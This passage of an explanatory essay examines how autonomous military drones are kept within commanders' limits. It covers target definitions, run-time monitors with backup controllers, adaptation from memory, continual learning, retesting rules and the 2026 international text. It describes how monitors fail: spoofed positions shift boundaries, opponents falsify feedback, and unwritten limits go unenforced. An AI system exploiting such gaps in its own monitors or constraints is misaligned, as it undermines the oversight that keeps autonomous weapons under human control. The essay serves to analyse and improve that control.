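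The formation was a "specific target group" when the commander approved the attack. Under the directive, a general class, such as one model of tank, is not such a group. Tanks that drive at 30 kilometres per hour for 20 minutes can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where they started, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If a drone finds a tank of the right model in that area, the tank's appearance doesn't show whether it belonged to the formation.

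The commander could have planned for this by approving attacks on any enemy tank near that road for the next half hour. That order might express the intent well, but the drones would then choose individual targets from a class, so they would probably count as autonomous weapons and need the senior review.

### Fixed constraints and run-time monitors

The simplest way to keep a weapon within its commander's limits is to program those limits as fixed constraints, such as a boundary on the map or a lock on weapon release. In January 2026 a Swedish drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the mission's limits and started it, and that a pilot stood by, connected throughout, but did not intervene.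 The test shows that a small drone can choose a target within limits that people have set. It is weaker evidence of what the drone would do if jamming cut the connection and something unexpected appeared.

A constraint does little good if the aircraft reaches it too fast to turn. A run-time monitor solves this by acting early and handing control to a simpler controller. Mao, Cai and Sha (2025), in *Real-DRL*, describe a version that they tested on a four-legged robot. Let s be the state of the machine, such as its position and speed. The safe states are those for which

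−c < Cs < c

where C picks out the quantities that matter and c holds their limits. The learned policy has control only inside a smaller region,

−ηc < Cs < ηc, with 0 < η < 1

When the machine reaches the edge of the smaller region, a trigger switches to a controller based on a physical model, which steers the machine back inside and then returns control to the policy. The space between the two regions allows for delays in sensing, computing and moving.

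How large that space must be depends on the machine. Suppose the aircraft on its way to the bridge has to stay within 10 kilometres of its planned track, and it heads straight for the limit at 250 metres per second. If the backup controller banks it at 60 degrees, the aircraft moves another

v² / (g tan 60°) ≈ 3.7 km

outwards before it flies parallel to the limit. A delay of one second adds 0.25 kilometres. The controller therefore has to take over about 6 kilometres from the track, which makes η about 0.6. A monitor that waited until 9 kilometres would detect the problem correctly and still let the aircraft cross the limit.

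The backup controller can also fail. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier designs for assuming it is always safe, when its physical model may be badly wrong in an unpredictable environment. Ice on the wings, for instance, could make the turn wider than the model predicts.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

The main weakness of a run-time monitor is that it can enforce only the limits someone wrote down. In the design by Mao and colleagues, C and c are "provided in advance". The aircraft could stay within its corridor, keep its fuel reserve and still fly into the unknown radar's beam, because none of its limits covers unknown radars.

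Planners can reduce the problem with broader limits, such as requiring the aircraft to stay 60 kilometres from any transmitter that is not on a list of harmless ones. This rule covers radars that nobody has described, but it would also turn the aircraft away from a new weather radar or an enemy's cheap transmitter. Broad limits are also more likely to conflict. An aircraft between a border and the 60-kilometre circle may be unable to respect both, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority.

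Other limits are hard to write as a formula. A monitor can check a distance with simple arithmetic, but to enforce "do not attack soldiers who are surrendering" it would need a classifier that recognises surrender. Like any classifier, it could encounter conditions that differ from its training data. Even a simple geographic boundary depends on a sensor to locate the aircraft. If an enemy shifts the aircraft's satellite position reading by 5 kilometres, the boundary the monitor enforces also shifts by 5 kilometres.

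### Adapting without changing the weights

A policy can adjust to new conditions during a flight without any change to its software. It keeps a short memory z of what it has recently observed and done:

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁), aₜ = π(oₜ, zₜ)

Here o is an observation and a is an action. The weights in f and π stay fixed, and only the memory changes. Under domain randomisation, the policy does better when its memory captures which settings apply, which means it can learn to infer those settings.

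For example, the strength of a radar signal at the aircraft falls with the square of the distance. If the signal from the unknown radar doubles in strength while the aircraft flies 12 kilometres towards it, the distance has shrunk by a factor of √2. The policy can therefore work out, without a library entry for the radar, that it was about 41 kilometres away and is now about 29.

The inference fails if conditions vary in a way that training did not include. A radar that halved its power during those 12 kilometres would seem no closer than before, and an opponent who knew how the policy worked could do this on purpose.

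Testers benefit because the software in the air is the software they approved, but a policy with memory takes more work to test than one without. The same observation can lead to different actions depending on what came before, so testers have to test whole sequences of events.

### The dispute over learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, criticise what they call "train-then-fix": training a policy, freezing its weights and retraining it only after performance has fallen. They argue that an agent in use should keep learning if the world is too complex for it to master in training and it still receives a reward signal that measures how well it is doing.

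They list four reasons why its world keeps changing, and all of them apply to the aircraft. The aircraft's own actions change how others behave, as when an enemy moves a radar to cover a route it often uses. Conditions also change for reasons unrelated to its actions, such as weather or wear. Its goals change when commanders issue new orders. And it meets things that were absent from training, such as the unknown radar. They think domain randomisation does not answer the argument, because it still assumes that developers can close the sim-to-real gap before deployment.

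Their best evidence comes from business. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to developers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. With this method it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its software for matching drivers and passengers learn from the results of its matches, and earned over $30 million more a year.

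These successes depend on frequent, reliable feedback and on mistakes that do little harm, conditions that combat rarely provides. Cursor records within moments whether a user has accepted a suggestion, and a bad suggestion does little harm. When an aircraft returns safely, there may be no evidence of whether the unknown radar detected it, and if it does not return, it sends back no report. An opponent can also falsify the feedback, for instance by ignoring an aircraft on several flights so that the system learns to treat a dangerous route as safe.

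The other objection is that once a system changes itself, its earlier test results no longer describe it. Suppose tests show that a classifier's error rate is at most 1%, and an update changes its answers for at most 2% of inputs. If all the changed answers are wrong, the error rate could be as high as 3%. After ten such updates, it could be as high as 21%. Even this weak guarantee fails for a policy that flies an aircraft, because one different turn early in a flight changes what the policy observes from then on. If every aircraft learned separately, a force of 50 would also have 50 policies to test.

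Lyft faced a milder version of this problem. Behdin and colleagues quote its engineers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company ran extensive experiments before it used the system everywhere.

The directive does not mention learning in flight, but its rule on retesting leaves little room for it, at least in any function that affects safety. Fixing the policy does not make it safe, because its test evidence also goes out of date when the enemy replaces its radars. The Department of Defense recognised this, since the directive requires tests to confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

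### Approving updates between missions

A middle course is for the aircraft to record what happens on each mission and for people to decide afterwards what it should learn. Engineers did this when they corrected the X-62A's agents between test flights, and the US Air Force does it when it reprograms aircraft for new radars. Cursor's method is closer to this than to an agent that rewrites itself while it works, because its developers collect feedback for an hour and a half to two hours and then release a new model.

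If the aircraft returns from the bridge with a recording of the unknown radar, the smallest update is to add the radar to the threat library, so that the next aircraft treats it as known. The policy stays the same, and engineers mainly have to check that the entry does not also match a friendly radar. They could also retrain the policy to fly around such radars, but would then have to repeat the earlier tests and run new ones. Or they could let the aircraft attack such radars when it has no link. That would change the state transition matrix and make the aircraft an autonomous weapon, so it would need senior approval before development and again before use.

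This approach cannot help the first aircraft that encounters the radar. It also works only if the tests keep up with the updates, and the Pentagon is under pressure to move faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a planned command's mission includes a call to "operationalize adaptation", and that the command should begin work by October 2027. The test office that the directive relies on to set standards for retesting has lost about half its staff.

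In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. This rule is sensible when a system gets a new paint colour or a second customer, but it is harder to apply to a retrained neural network. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is real when drones are already attacking.

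New Pentagon rules on software took effect in the same month. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Developers must also record which models and important datasets they used. These records would help engineers trace a fault to the update that caused it. But nobody can judge a million new weights by reading them, as a reviewer can with code, so approval of a retrained policy has to rest on tests.

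### The international text of September 2026

The directive binds only the US Defense Department. On 5 September 2026 the 128 states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon, agreed on a legally non-binding text about lethal autonomous weapons. TechRadar reports that the United States and Russia pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgement and control. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, told Reuters that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

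Human judgement was a likely point of conflict because governments disagree about what the term should require. As Just Security explains, the US has deliberately left "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. An undefined term suits a directive, which senior officials can apply to one weapon at a time, but in an agreement among 128 states it lets each government decide whether it complies.

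A non-binding text can still be useful if it gives governments a common vocabulary and includes the states that build the weapons. A strict treaty without the United States and Russia would mainly bind countries with fewer such weapons. But the compromise falls short of the treaty that Human Rights Watch wants and of the legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons that the United Nations had hoped to conclude by 2026.

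The directive is stronger in one respect, because US commanders must follow it and it specifies what a weapon must do when it cannot stay within its limits. But the Pentagon can waive the directive's senior review or rewrite the whole text without asking any other country.
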